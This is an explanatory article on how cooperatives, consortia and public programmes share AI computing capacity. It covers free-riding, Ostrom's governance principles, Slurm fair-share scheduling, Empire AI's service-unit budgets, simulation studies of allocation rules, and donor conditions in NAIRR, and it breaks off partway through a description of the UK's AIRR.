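# Governance and free-riding in cooperatives and consortia that pool AI compute

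## What is pooled AI compute, and why is it hard to share?

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most of that work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images that also suit the arithmetic of AI. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, by passing large amounts of data through it. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A pool is an arrangement in which several parties share computing capacity under common rules. Pools usually measure use in GPU-hours, with one GPU-hour being the use of one GPU for one hour.

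Parties pool compute mainly because AI chips are expensive. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), a study of a university cluster with 319 GPUs, puts the cost of a single Nvidia Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) points out that universities can buy or rent far fewer such chips than large companies can.

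### Four kinds of pool

Pools differ in who owns the machines, who pays for them and who decides how they run.

| Kind of pool | Who owns the hardware | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cooperative | The members, singly or jointly | Members, in machines or fees | Members, usually with one vote each |
| Consortium | The member institutions, or a body they set up | The institutions, often with state money or gifts | A board of the institutions |
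| Public research compute | A government, a public laboratory or a company under contract | Taxpayers, sometimes with corporate donations | Officials and review panels |
| Volunteer network | Individuals, each with their own machine | Each volunteer, in hardware and electricity | Whoever writes the software and its rules |

Working examples rarely fit a row exactly. In June 2026 Graze, a developer of social-media software, announced co/core, a small cooperative whose members run open AI models for one another on computers they already own. A user pays in tokens. The owner of the machine that did the work receives 95% of them, and the rest goes into a common account that pays a monthly dividend to all active users. Silicon Florist's *another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of cocore* (2026) places the scheme in the Rochdale tradition, named after the nineteenth-century English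 shop whose customers owned it and shared its surplus. The economics are cooperative, but at launch a single exchange matched all the jobs to machines, and owning a machine does not in itself give a member a say over the exchange.

New York launched Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's leading universities access to high-performance computing. Public research compute is a wider category. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) include any scheme that uses government funds to give particular groups access, such as state supercomputers, networks of smaller centres and vouchers for commercial cloud services. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States combines federal machines with donations from companies. Nagar and Eaves reckon its capacity at about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, probably too little for the country's researchers. Its European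 counterpart, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free time on supercomputers in several countries. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that neither programme lets its users write the rules.

A volunteer network pools computing time that strangers contribute when their machines are idle. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes one for inference that accepts hardware such as a student's graphics card or a design studio's workstation at night. This network is a borderline case because it pays its contributors.

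### A club with a pasture inside

When one member's job occupies a GPU for an hour, nobody else can use that hour. If no job occupies it, the hour is lost to everybody, because machine time cannot be stored. In *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, Zang and Andrade (2025), of the compute-market company Gensyn, compare it to electricity, which goes to waste if nobody consumes it. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts on compute, which, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), use one hour on an H100 as their standard unit. A futures contract can fix next month's price, but it cannot save an unused hour for later.

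Chips are also physical things, so their owner can easily lock others out and can measure what each user consumes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts hardware with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy without using them up.

One person's use of a pure public good, such as a published scientific result, takes nothing from others, and nobody can keep others from benefiting. A compute pool differs on both counts. It is closer to a club because it can exclude outsiders. Among its members, it resembles a shared pasture, where everyone has the right to graze and whatever one animal eats is unavailable to the rest. The resemblance is closer when demand is high. An extra job barely affects other members in a slack week, but it delays somebody else's job in the week before a conference deadline. Unlike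 grass, which may not recover from overgrazing, next week's GPU-hours arrive however heavily members used this week's. However, overuse can make members less willing to keep paying for the machines.

Most clusters ration computing time with a queue. A user requests part of the cluster for a stated time. *Resource Allocation using Virtual Clusters* (2010) explains that the job then waits until it can have exclusive use of that part.

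### What two laboratories gain

Suppose two laboratories own eight GPUs each, which gives each 1,344 GPU-hours a week (8 × 168). Laboratory A needs 2,688 GPU-hours before a deadline at the end of the first week. Laboratory B needs the same amount in the second week, and each has nothing to run in its other week. Alone, each finishes half of its work in time and leaves its machines idle for a week. If they pool their GPUs, A uses all sixteen in the first week, B uses them in the second, and both finish everything. To do as well separately, each would have to buy eight more GPUs, for $240,000 to $320,000 at the Blackwell price.

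Real laboratories do not take turns so neatly. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being busy in any given week, independently of the other. Sharing helps in the half of weeks when only one is busy and can use the other's idle machines, so average use of the machines rises from 50% to 75%. Laboratories that write for the same conferences will gain less, because their busy weeks coincide. If both are busy and B's jobs reach the queue first, A may even get less than its own eight machines would have given it. Formal allocation rules are meant to prevent this.

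The assumption of uneven demand is realistic. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes academic use as intense during training runs and close to zero between them, and estimates average use below 30% when each researcher has their own machine. But pooling does not by itself keep machines busy. Sheinberg and colleagues spent ten days monitoring a cluster with 150 users from 12 departments. The median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, yet the processors did only 29% of the computing they could have done. The queue assigned whole GPUs, so a job that needed a small fraction of one held all of it, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of the chip's processing units on average.

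### Why each would rather the other paid

Suppose each of the two laboratories can buy one more machine that both may use. A machine costs its buyer 6 units of value and is worth 4 to each laboratory, since each can use it about half the time. Each machine is therefore worth 8 to the pair, which is more than it costs.

| | B buys | B does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
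| **A does not buy** | A gains 4, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If B buys, A gets 4 by holding back and only 2 by buying. If B holds back, A gets nothing by also holding back and loses 2 by buying. A does better by holding back in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so neither buys, and each misses the gain of 2 they would get if both bought. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Unlike clean air, pooled compute can be withheld from a member who has not bought any. A laboratory that holds back while the other buys then gets 0 instead of 4, so a laboratory that expects the other to buy does better by buying too. One that doubts the other will buy will still hold back, because a lone buyer loses 2. With exclusion, cooperation therefore depends on whether the laboratories trust each other to buy, and the pool can exclude members only for conduct it can observe.

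### Four ways to free-ride

Free-riding means benefiting from a pool while contributing less than one's share of its cost. In the simplest case, shown in the table, a member contributes too little. A member may also promise a good machine and deliver an unreliable one or, in a volunteer network, send back a made-up answer without doing the computation. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* proposes deterring this with unpredictable audits, using a contributor's recent earnings as collateral.

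Members claim too much in the queue when they request more processors or hours than a job needs, blocking time that others could have used. In Sheinberg and colleagues' sample, only about a fifth of jobs had a running time within a factor of two of what the user had requested. This inaccuracy is weak evidence of greed, because many of the misjudged requests were too short, and 34% of all jobs ran into their time limit, a few by design. An overlong request also tends to delay the user who makes it, because the scheduler has to find a larger gap. Much of the over-requesting is probably guesswork, but other members lose the same hours either way.

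A member can also reserve capacity and leave it idle. On the same cluster, jobs in which the GPU did nothing throughout took 2.82% of all reserved GPU-time, most of it in reservations longer than eight hours. Idleness is far worse in interactive work such as notebook sessions, where a researcher runs code in pieces and keeps the GPU while reading, thinking or away. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that GPUs reserved for such sessions were idle over 81% of the time, and that nearly 70% of them did no work at all during the session. A pool that counts only reserved hours would record these idle GPUs as in use.

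The last form is leaving while still owing the others machine time. Laboratory A, whose busy week comes first, could use all sixteen GPUs and withdraw before B's turn. GPU hours cannot be saved, so A could make up the time only by lending B machines later. Credit systems have the same problem. co/core grants each new user a million tokens before that user has contributed anything. If someone spends them and leaves, the owners of the machines they used hold tokens that only the remaining members can honor by providing machine time.

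### Olson's argument and Ostrom's reply

The economist Mancur Olson generalized the reasoning behind the payoff table in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He showed that if a shared good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction F of that value has reason to provide the good alone only if F is greater than C/V. In the example, C is 6 and V is 8, so a laboratory would need more than three quarters of the benefit, and each gets half. In a group of a hundred equal members, each gets one hundredth, so no member has reason to pay for the good alone unless it is worth more than a hundred times its cost. Olson concluded that large groups therefore fail to serve their common interest unless someone compels the members to contribute or offers a separate reward to those who do. Small groups sometimes provide the good, though usually less of it than would be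 best for them.

Groups whose members benefit unequally do somewhat better, at the expense of the largest member. If laboratory A instead gets 80% of the benefit, its share is 6.4, which is more than the cost, so it buys the machine and B gets 1.6 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgment by it. The large member can threaten to contribute less, but the small members know it would lose the most by doing so. Olson's remedy was to split the cost of each addition in proportion to how much each member benefits from it.

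Olson's argument concerns goods from which no member can be excluded. He thought it still held when one person's use slightly reduces another's, but a pool that bars non-payers already has the separate reward for contributing that he called for. His argument applies more strongly to benefits that a pool cannot withhold from individual members, such as those from the unpaid work of sitting on its committees, checking its usage records and bargaining with suppliers.

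Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel memorial prize in economics, responded with case studies of irrigation systems, fisheries, pastures and forests that their users had governed for long periods without dividing them into private plots or handing them to the state. She found eight features that tended to be present in the systems that lasted and missing from those that failed. Garrido-Merchán restates these features for AI, and the right-hand column below illustrates what each could mean in a compute pool.

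| Ostrom's principle | A version for a compute pool |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of members and of the machines that belong to the pool |
| Rules that suit local conditions and tie benefits to contributions | More machine time for those who supply more; separate limits for short tests and long training runs |
| Collective choice | Users can change the rules of the queue |
| Monitoring | Members, or staff who answer to them, check the usage records |
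| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then lower priority, then suspension |
| Quick and cheap settlement of conflicts | A small committee that rules on disputes within days |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Governments and host institutions let the members run the pool |
| Nested layers | A department's queue within a university's, within a national pool |

The list describes what durable institutions had in common, which does not prove that adopting those features makes an institution durable. Farmers who have shared a canal for generations also know one another better than most users of a cluster do. Garrido-Merchán's qualitative assessment rates graduated sanctions as one of the least developed areas in AI commons, which have few ways to deal with free-riding short of expulsion.

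### Weights without machines

Control of compute is also a form of political power. Some developers release open weights, model parameters that anyone can download, but these are of little use to people without machines to run them. Garrido-Merchán argues that open weights leave power as concentrated as before if only a few people or organizations control the compute that serves them. Graze started co/core for a related reason. It says that on June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, and that the models became unavailable worldwide because the company had no clean way to comply in part. Graze proposes that many people who each hold a little capacity pool it to run open models that no single institution can switch off. Others go further and propose such pools as a counterweight to abuses of power, which would require the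 pools to decide and act quickly. co/core is a long way from that. Graze calls it an experiment "held together with tape" and advises against trusting it with confidential work.

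## How do pools divide machine time among their members?

Members of a pool need a rule for whose jobs run on its machines and when. New York's Empire AI tried two rules within a year and then added an annual budget, so its history shows the drawbacks of each method. Its first cluster, Alpha, opened at the University at Buffalo in October 2024. It began with 13 nodes, or servers, of eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. A second cluster, Beta, followed in 2026 with 288 newer B200 GPUs.

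### Priority weeks

Empire AI gives each member institution an equal allocation of time. At first it did this with a rota. From December 2024, six institutions took turns having priority on part of Alpha for a week, starting each Monday. The priority institution's jobs started there ahead of anyone else's. If another institution's running job was in the way, the scheduler cancelled it after a few minutes, which is called preemption, and put it back in the queue.

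Harrison explained in *Institutional allocations and job scheduling/preemption*, part of the consortium's user guide, that the rota was meant to let each institution get its share, spare its large jobs a long wait, and leave few machines idle. Large jobs are difficult to schedule because one that needs 48 GPUs at once cannot start until 48 are free together, which may take very long if small jobs keep filling the gaps. Preemption frees the GPUs in minutes. Until the priority institution needs the nodes, other members can use them, so they do not sit empty.

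When a running job is cancelled, its owner loses all the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state from which it can resume. Without a checkpoint, the job starts again from the beginning. A job on eight GPUs that saves its state every six hours can lose up to 48 GPU-hours each time it is cancelled. The University of Pittsburgh's *Preemptible Partitions* warns that, on a queue where running jobs can be cancelled, long jobs without checkpoints may restart repeatedly and never finish.

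A rota also assigns time regardless of when researchers need the machines. With six institutions, each waited five weeks between turns, even if a deadline fell in between. Jobs still waiting when the week ended went back to the general queue, as McLennan notes in *Slurm Partitions (Queues)*.

Priority originally covered 12 of the 13 nodes, but in February 2025 Empire AI cut this to six because most jobs used only one node and other users needed more access. On September 1, 2025, the consortium dropped the priority week and moved every queue to fair-share scheduling, which lowers the priority of those who have recently used more than their share. Harrison's notice gave no reason. The number of small jobs probably contributed, and growth in membership may have too. The University of Rochester's *Empire AI* (2025) listed nine eligible institutions that August, so each would have waited eight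 weeks between turns.

### How a fair-share queue ranks jobs

Under fair-share, a job's place in the queue depends mainly on a score. Empire AI uses Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, and SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, from the company that develops it, gives the formula:

priority = site + W(age) × age + W(association) × association + W(share) × fair-share + W(size) × size + W(partition) × partition + W(QOS) × QOS + the sum of W(r) × r for each resource r − nice

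The administrators choose each weight, W. Each weight multiplies a factor that normally runs from 0 to 1, so the weight is the most points that factor can add.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Age | Time in the queue; by default it reaches 1 after seven days |
| Fair-share | How little the user and their institution have used lately, compared with their share |
| Size | Nodes or processors requested; administrators can favor large jobs or small ones |
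| Partition | The priority of the group of nodes that the job asks for |
| QOS | The quality-of-service tier, such as an urgent or a low-cost one |
| Association | The priority that administrators attach to an account |
| Resources | How much of each resource, such as GPUs or memory, the job requests |
| Site | Points that administrators add by a rule of their own |
| Nice | Points that users subtract to put their own less urgent jobs further back |

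Empire AI uses weights of 50,000 for fair-share, 10,000 for age and 5,000 for size, according to Arias in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model*. Suppose two jobs compete under those weights. Job P has waited 17 hours, needs a tenth of the cluster and comes from a group that has used little machine time. Job Q has waited a week, needs three tenths of the cluster and comes from a group that has used a lot.

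| | Job P | Job Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-share points | 0.7 × 50,000 = 35,000 | 0.4 × 50,000 = 20,000 |
| Age points | 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 | 1.0 × 10,000 = 10,000 |
| Size points | 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 | 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 |
| Total | 36,500 | 31,500 |
| Total with a fair-share weight of 20,000 | 15,500 | 19,500 |

P runs first. If the administrators cut the fair-share weight to 20,000 and change nothing else, Q runs first. The order flips at a weight of about 33,300. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which member goes first, even if the change looks like routine maintenance.

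Slurm considers jobs that can preempt others, and jobs with reservations, before it compares scores. It also lets a small job with a low score start early in a gap if this does not delay a higher-ranked job.

According to SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, Slurm's default method for calculating the fair-share factor starts by dividing each institution's share of the machine by its fraction of recent use. An institution with a 10% share scores 0.5 if it accounted for 20% of recent use, and 2 if it accounted for 5%. Slurm ranks the institutions by this score and then ranks the users within each. The top user overall gets a factor of 1, and the others get lower factors according to their rank.

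Under this method, a newcomer at a heavy-using institution ranks below the heaviest user at a light-using one. Ranking can also magnify small differences. Suppose two institutions have 50 users each and one has used slightly less than the other. Its highest-ranked user gets a factor of 1.0, while the other institution's gets 0.5. At Empire AI's weights, that creates a gap of 25,000 points, while a job's age and size together can add at most 15,000. SchedMD advises administrators to choose the other weights carefully when they use this method.

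Fair-share also doesn't guarantee any member a specific time. An institution with a deadline can expect a good place in the queue if it has used little machine time recently, but it cannot count on 48 GPUs on a given Monday as it could during its priority week. And because Slurm only reorders waiting jobs, a light user may still have to wait for long jobs to finish.

Empire AI adds fixed limits to the scores. Arias writes that no institution may occupy more than 96 of Alpha's 192 GPUs at once, and no user may have more than 30 jobs running or 200 in the system. The institutional limit stops one university from filling the cluster, but it would leave half of the GPUs idle when only one university has work to run.

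### A yearly budget in service units

Slurm gradually discounts past use. With its default half-life of seven days, 1,000 GPU-hours count as 500 after a week and as about 4 after eight weeks. If an institution took most of the machine in January, that use would barely lower its priority in April. Fair-share therefore evens out use over weeks but does not ensure equal totals over a year.

A pool can use a budget to divide machine time among its members. Empire AI measures use in service units (SUs), which put different machines on one scale. One GPU-hour counts as 1 SU on Alpha and 2 on Beta, according to Harrison's *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (2025). An hour on a node without GPUs counts as 0.5, and storing a terabyte for a month counts as 8.333, up to 100 terabytes. The charge for a job is its duration times the resources it holds times the SU rate, so a reserved GPU uses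 the same number of SUs whether it is busy or idle.

Harrison put the yearly supply at about 6.3 million SUs. The GPUs alone would account for that if they ran all year, or 8,760 hours:

- Alpha, with 144 GPUs at the time: 144 × 8,760 × 1 ≈ 1.26 million SUs
- Beta: 288 × 8,760 × 2 ≈ 5.05 million SUs

Nine institutions each get 0.7 million SUs. The consortium now has ten members; RPI's *Empire AI* includes the Flatiron Institute, which was not on Rochester's list. Harrison assumed 35 projects per institution, which gives an average project about 20,000 SUs, enough to run 2.3 H100 GPUs all year. He estimated that the same computing would cost about $80,000 on Amazon's cloud. A project that stores 50 terabytes uses 5,000 SUs for storage and has enough left to run 1.7 GPUs all year.

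Kovatch and Gai (2025) calculate in *Empire AI Town Hall* that an average allocation would run one of Beta's 72-GPU racks for nearly six days. If an institution instead gave its whole 0.7 million SUs to one project, that project could use all of Beta for about 50 days. Even with equal shares among institutions, each member has to choose between many modest projects and a few large ones. Columbia, for example, initially lets an approved project request only 2,000 SUs and considers further requests case by case.

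Even with equal shares, researchers can pay different amounts. Columbia lists the price of an SU at $0.50 and pays half of it for its own users. An average project would therefore cost researchers $10,000 at the full rate and $5,000 at Columbia.

The multipliers also influence which machine people use. Harrison wrote in *Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)* that Beta should be up to seven times as fast as Alpha at training. If that figure compares the two whole systems, each Beta GPU does up to 3.5 times the training work of an Alpha GPU at only twice the rate, since Beta has twice as many GPUs. But jobs on Beta must request at least four GPUs, according to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information*, and some software needs rebuilding for its different type of central processor. The rates therefore favor projects that are already large.

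Jobs in faster queues also use up more of a user's computing time. Arias, in *Empire AI Grace*, gives the rates for the nodes without GPUs. Using four of them for a day takes 48 SUs in the standard queue, 96 in the priority queue and 24 in a slower queue for long jobs. Under the old rota, an institution got priority when its week came round. Now users get priority by giving up computing time they could have used later, so they have a reason to save the priority queue for urgent work.

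A project that uses up its allocation can continue in a free, low-priority queue, where any job may be preempted. Harrison says the queue is meant to let projects end smoothly, keep the machines full, and encourage projects to use their allocations promptly. It takes little machine time from paying users, since their jobs can preempt the free ones. But it weakens the limit that an allocation sets. A project could spend its whole allocation early at the priority rate and then run jobs for free for the rest of the year, losing very little unless the cluster is busy, when it would lose a lot.

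It is still unknown how well the budget works. According to the University at Buffalo, Empire AI enforces allocations from October 1, 2026, and the current round runs until June 2027. The university also reports that researchers submitted many more proposals than the system could support, so the limits will probably matter.

### Credits, pledges and lighter rules

DiRAC, a British service for theoretical physics, astronomy and cosmology, awards credits for processor time by peer review instead of starting from equal shares. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Britain should share research computing, reports that DiRAC's reviewers assess about 67 applications a round and judge the science separately from the case for computing time. DiRAC can give most of its time to the strongest proposals wherever they come from. At Empire AI, a good project may lose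 out to a weaker one elsewhere because its own university has many other good projects. The drawback of peer review is the staff time it takes. Operators of British facilities told Zachariadis and colleagues that one allocation review takes about 60 to 100 hours. Unspent DiRAC credits expire each quarter.

The ACCESS programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, reviews larger requests more closely. ACCESS's *Use credits* lists limits of 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits for the three lower tiers. Researchers in these tiers get half their credits at the start and half after a progress report. Most requests get an answer within a day, according to ACCESS (2026), but the top tier requires a ten-page proposal and a panel review. A research group cannot avoid the panel by applying repeatedly under one grant, because ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* caps the total credits per grant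 at the third tier's limit.

Researchers win ACCESS credits first and choose a machine afterwards. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* explains that each machine has a fixed exchange rate. On DeltaAI, a cluster in Illinois, the second tier covers requests of up to 11,250 H100-hours, according to Illinois Computes, which implies a rate of about 133 credits per H100-hour. The maximum request is enough to run 1.3 H100s all year, a little over half of Empire AI's average project. The Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management*, a guide for astronomers on a sky survey, notes that researchers can turn unused machine time back into credits.

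The weak point is the exchange rate between credits and machine time. ACCESS tells providers that the organization running a machine sets its rate. If GPU time requires too few credits, the GPU queue fills up while other machines sit idle. If it requires too many, groups whose work needs GPUs get less computing from the same award than groups that can use ordinary processors. ACCESS may have avoided the worst of these problems because it has had spare capacity. In the top-tier round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS gave 90 projects more than 4 million GPU-hours, and the average project received 90% of what it asked for.

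The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from the particle collider at CERN, relies on participating institutions to pledge capacity to the common system. These pledges divide the cost of supplying machines, so they have to specify how much useful work the machines will do. A thousand processor cores from one institution may do much less work than a thousand newer ones from another. Since 2023 the grid has measured capacity with HEPScore, a benchmark that runs real software from the experiments. Zachariadis and colleagues report that its results are reproducible to better than 1%, even across different types of processor, and recommend it as a model for exchange rates in Britain. AI pools would need their own version, since a chip's advantage in training can differ greatly from its advantage in inference.

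JASMIN, a British facility for environmental data, has the lightest rules of the group. It has about 55,000 processor cores but is short of disk space. It therefore sets quotas for storage and allocates computing through a fair-share queue for each consortium of users, on the general principle that nobody may monopolize the machines. This suits a pool where computing is not the main shortage. Empire AI has more demand for GPUs than it can meet, and the same approach would leave it with the problem that old use stops counting.

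### Testing the rules on simulated queues

Operators rarely know how much better a different rule would be, because they cannot rerun the same month under it. Zachariadis and colleagues tried to find out by simulation. They also interviewed staff at seven British organizations that run or fund research computing, and surveyed ten people. Six of the ten worked on or managed computing systems and four came from funders and other institutions, so the survey reflects the views of people around the users more than those of users themselves. Respondents variously defined fairness as scientific merit, equal access, a return in proportion to funding, or support for national priorities.

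No British facility could release its job records in time, so the simulations drew on a year of records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University in Indiana. Anvil's queues were short in that period, and the researchers generated artificial workloads with the same kinds of jobs but more competition. The simulated cluster had 38,400 ordinary processor cores, so the results are only a rough guide to AI pools, where jobs often need many GPUs at once. Each figure also comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much chance contributed.

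In Experiment 1, a search program varied Slurm's weights for age, fair-share, size and QOS, and kept the settings that no other setting beat on every measure. Jobs waited an average of 342 minutes under the setting with the shortest average wait, against 380 under the one that kept the machines busiest. The shorter-wait setting also had a lower average slowdown, 8.6 against 13.3, and its utilization was only 0.3 percentage points lower. Slowdown is the time from submission to completion divided by the running time, so a one-hour job that waits three hours has a slowdown of 4. No setting was best on every measure, which supports the researchers' view that choosing weights is a policy decision.

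But the weights did little to equalize service among accounts. The gap in average slowdown between the best-served and worst-served accounts stayed between 552 and 565 in all the representative settings. The search also seems unreliable. When told to minimize only waiting, it ended with an average wait of 966 minutes, nearly three times that of the combined search on what the researchers describe as the same type of workload. Either the two runs differed in some way the researchers don't explain, or the search missed much better settings, so the direction of the trade-offs is more believable than their size.

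Experiment 2 compared simple rules with a schedule computed by a program that was given every job's arrival time and running time in advance.

| Rule, under heavy load | Utilization | Average wait (minutes) | Average slowdown | Gap between accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 76.6% | 83.5 | 1.76 | 17.4 |
| First come, first served | 75.5% | 112.7 | 4.11 | 102.1 |
| Priority by job size | 73.7% | 81.1 | 1.86 | 17.4 |
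| Tuned weights | 73.7% | 82.8 | 2.05 | 24.1 |

Two simple rules had slightly shorter waits than the schedule computed with knowledge of future jobs. This is possible because that schedule minimized a weighted total of completion times, not the average wait, and because the program stopped before proving its answer was the best. Zachariadis and colleagues conclude that operators should tune their existing schedulers rather than replace them. Their case against replacement is good, but their case for tuning is weaker because priority by job size matched or beat the tuned weights on every measure in the table.

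The choice of rule hardly mattered on Anvil's real records. Demand used only a quarter of the machine under every rule, and average waits ranged from about two to five minutes. Still, a fair-share rule left a gap of 25.6 between accounts, compared with 6.8 for priority by size. Fair-share evens out how much people use rather than how long they wait, so it may not help much in a pool whose members complain about delays.

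### When jobs can move between sites

Many pools have machines in several places, and a member's jobs could run at whichever site is free. In Experiment 4, Zachariadis and colleagues simulated two sites, A and B, each with its own first-come, first-served queue. A program called a broker assigned each arriving job to a site. In the first case, A was nearly idle and B was busy.

| Rule for moving jobs | Average wait (minutes) | Jobs moved from A to B | Jobs moved from B to A |
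|---|---|---|---|
| None may move | 127.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wherever the job should finish first | 4.0 | 5,974 | 13,402 |
| Same, with a penalty for moving | 18.9 | 739 | 22,466 |
| Only if the time saved passes a threshold | 4.7 | 1,748 | 8,316 |
| Same, and only if the other site has room | 9.0 | 1,748 | 8,751 |

Almost any sharing was far better than none. The threshold rule is perhaps the most attractive, because it kept nearly all of the benefit with about half as many moves. The unrestricted rule would probably do worse in practice than in the table, because the simulation left out the time needed to copy data between sites, and AI training sets can be very large.

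Sharing also helped when both sites were busy, since their peaks came at different times. Unrestricted movement cut the average wait from 134 minutes to 51. In another case, where only B had GPUs, the threshold rule gave a shorter average wait than unrestricted movement (1.0 minute against 1.3). This conflicts with the researchers' own summary that unrestricted movement looks best on overall averages.

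They nevertheless favor some restriction, by analogy with Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down because each driver takes the route that is fastest for them alone. The simulations did not produce such a result, because opening the sites to each other reduced the average wait in every case. The researchers worry that visiting jobs could crowd out a site's own users, but acknowledge that they did not measure this. When A was nearly idle, the harm to its users was probably small on average, because the average wait across all jobs was only four minutes. With both sites busy, the average was still 51 minutes, so one site could have lost more while the other gained. A member deciding whether to open its machines to the rest would need to know its own users' waits before and after the change.

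## Who decides what the pooled compute is for?

An allocation rule can set how much machine time each member gets without settling what the time should be used for. Empire AI lets each university choose, for example, between cancer research and language models. A national pool funded by taxpayers has no such members, so someone at the center has to choose.

The four standards of fairness that Zachariadis and colleagues heard from their respondents lead to different choices. Suppose a pool has 900,000 GPU-hours and three groups, A, B and C, each ask for 600,000. Reviewers rank A's proposal first, B's second and C's third. B's university paid two thirds of the cost of the machines, and the other two universities paid a sixth each. C works on fusion energy, which the government has declared a priority.

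| Standard | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific merit | 600,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Equal access | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Proportion to funding | 150,000 | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| National priority, then merit | 300,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

Each group does best under a different standard, so the choice of standard largely decides which group benefits most. If each group needs its full 600,000 hours to finish training a model, equal access splits the hours and leaves all three models unfinished, while every other standard produces one working model.

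Most public programs mix these standards. The American and British ones started from similar aims but put different people in charge of the mixture.

### The National AI Research Resource

In a 2020 act, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, to work with the White House to study a national AI resource. A task force with members from government, universities and private organizations planned the resource from June 2021 to April 2023. NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024.

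The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. By then NSF was looking for a permanent operator. On September 1, 2026, it announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot had by then connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources. NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

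The award is $7 million a year. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which sets the terms of the competition, bars the center from spending the money on buying or running the machines that researchers use, on doing its own research, or on holding competitions for which resources join the pool. The center's job is to coordinate suppliers, build a single website for requests, and help users. NSF and its partner agencies set the goals, and an NSF office supervises the center. Further funding depends partly on NAIRR's priorities at the time.

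Users will have a forum, independent of the center, with an elected chair and board. NSF wants the forum to share good practice and pass on feedback. This gives researchers a way to complain, but it falls well short of Ostrom's principle that users should be able to change the rules.

For now, researchers request time through the pilot's website. Operations teams that NSF funds separately from the new center manage the review of requests, allocate resources and support successful applicants. The center has a year to propose how it would take over this work, and any transfer must take at least six months after NSF approves it. The pilot's teams could therefore still be managing the reviews well into 2028.

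### What the donors get to choose

NAIRR owns no large machine. Davies and Vipra put the pilot's resources at $30 million in federal money and $80 million in private contributions. According to NSF's published list of gifts, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. If both sources count the same pledges, these two companies account for more than 60% of the private total. Much of that total consists of credits and services, which probably cost the donors less than their stated value.

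Some donors offer their resources for general use, while others attach a purpose.

| Donor | Gift | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud credits | At least 20 research projects |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model | Ten researchers working on climate change |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or accounts | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
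| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours | Training a foundation model for science |
| Cerebras | Time on its AI systems, and staff time | Pilot projects, with staff helping to select and define them |

A supplier can therefore influence which projects it hosts in at least two ways. It can restrict its gift to a particular subject, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and its employees can help select projects. Cerebras offered its staff for this purpose, and NSF's terms for the operations center describe companies' technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization of their respective resources". The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor that pledged $500,000, is also to co-sponsor future calls for proposals.

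A donor that dislikes how NAIRR uses its gift can decline to give again, though it has no formal veto over individual projects. NSF has little bargaining power when private contributions are more than twice the federal ones. The restrictions matter most for research on the donors' own products. Under the gifts in the table, a researcher who wants to test an AI model for deceptive behavior can ask for OpenAI's credits but not for Anthropic's, because Anthropic's are for climate work. This gives the companies some control over which models outsiders examine with the program's help. Projects that suit no donor depend on federal machines or on gifts without conditions.

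### A ministry in charge

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025. The government pays for its machines, universities run them, and researchers, smaller companies and public bodies use them for free. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel ones. The ministry responsible was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), though guidance from September 2026 refers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

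The ministry's policy is openly selective. In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, ministers complained that earlier programs had tried to keep machines full when they should have sought results. They adopted the principle of "Inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone may apply but the government will not spread capacity thinly. The roadmap divides AIRR into three tracks:

- general use, with short projects and a simple application;
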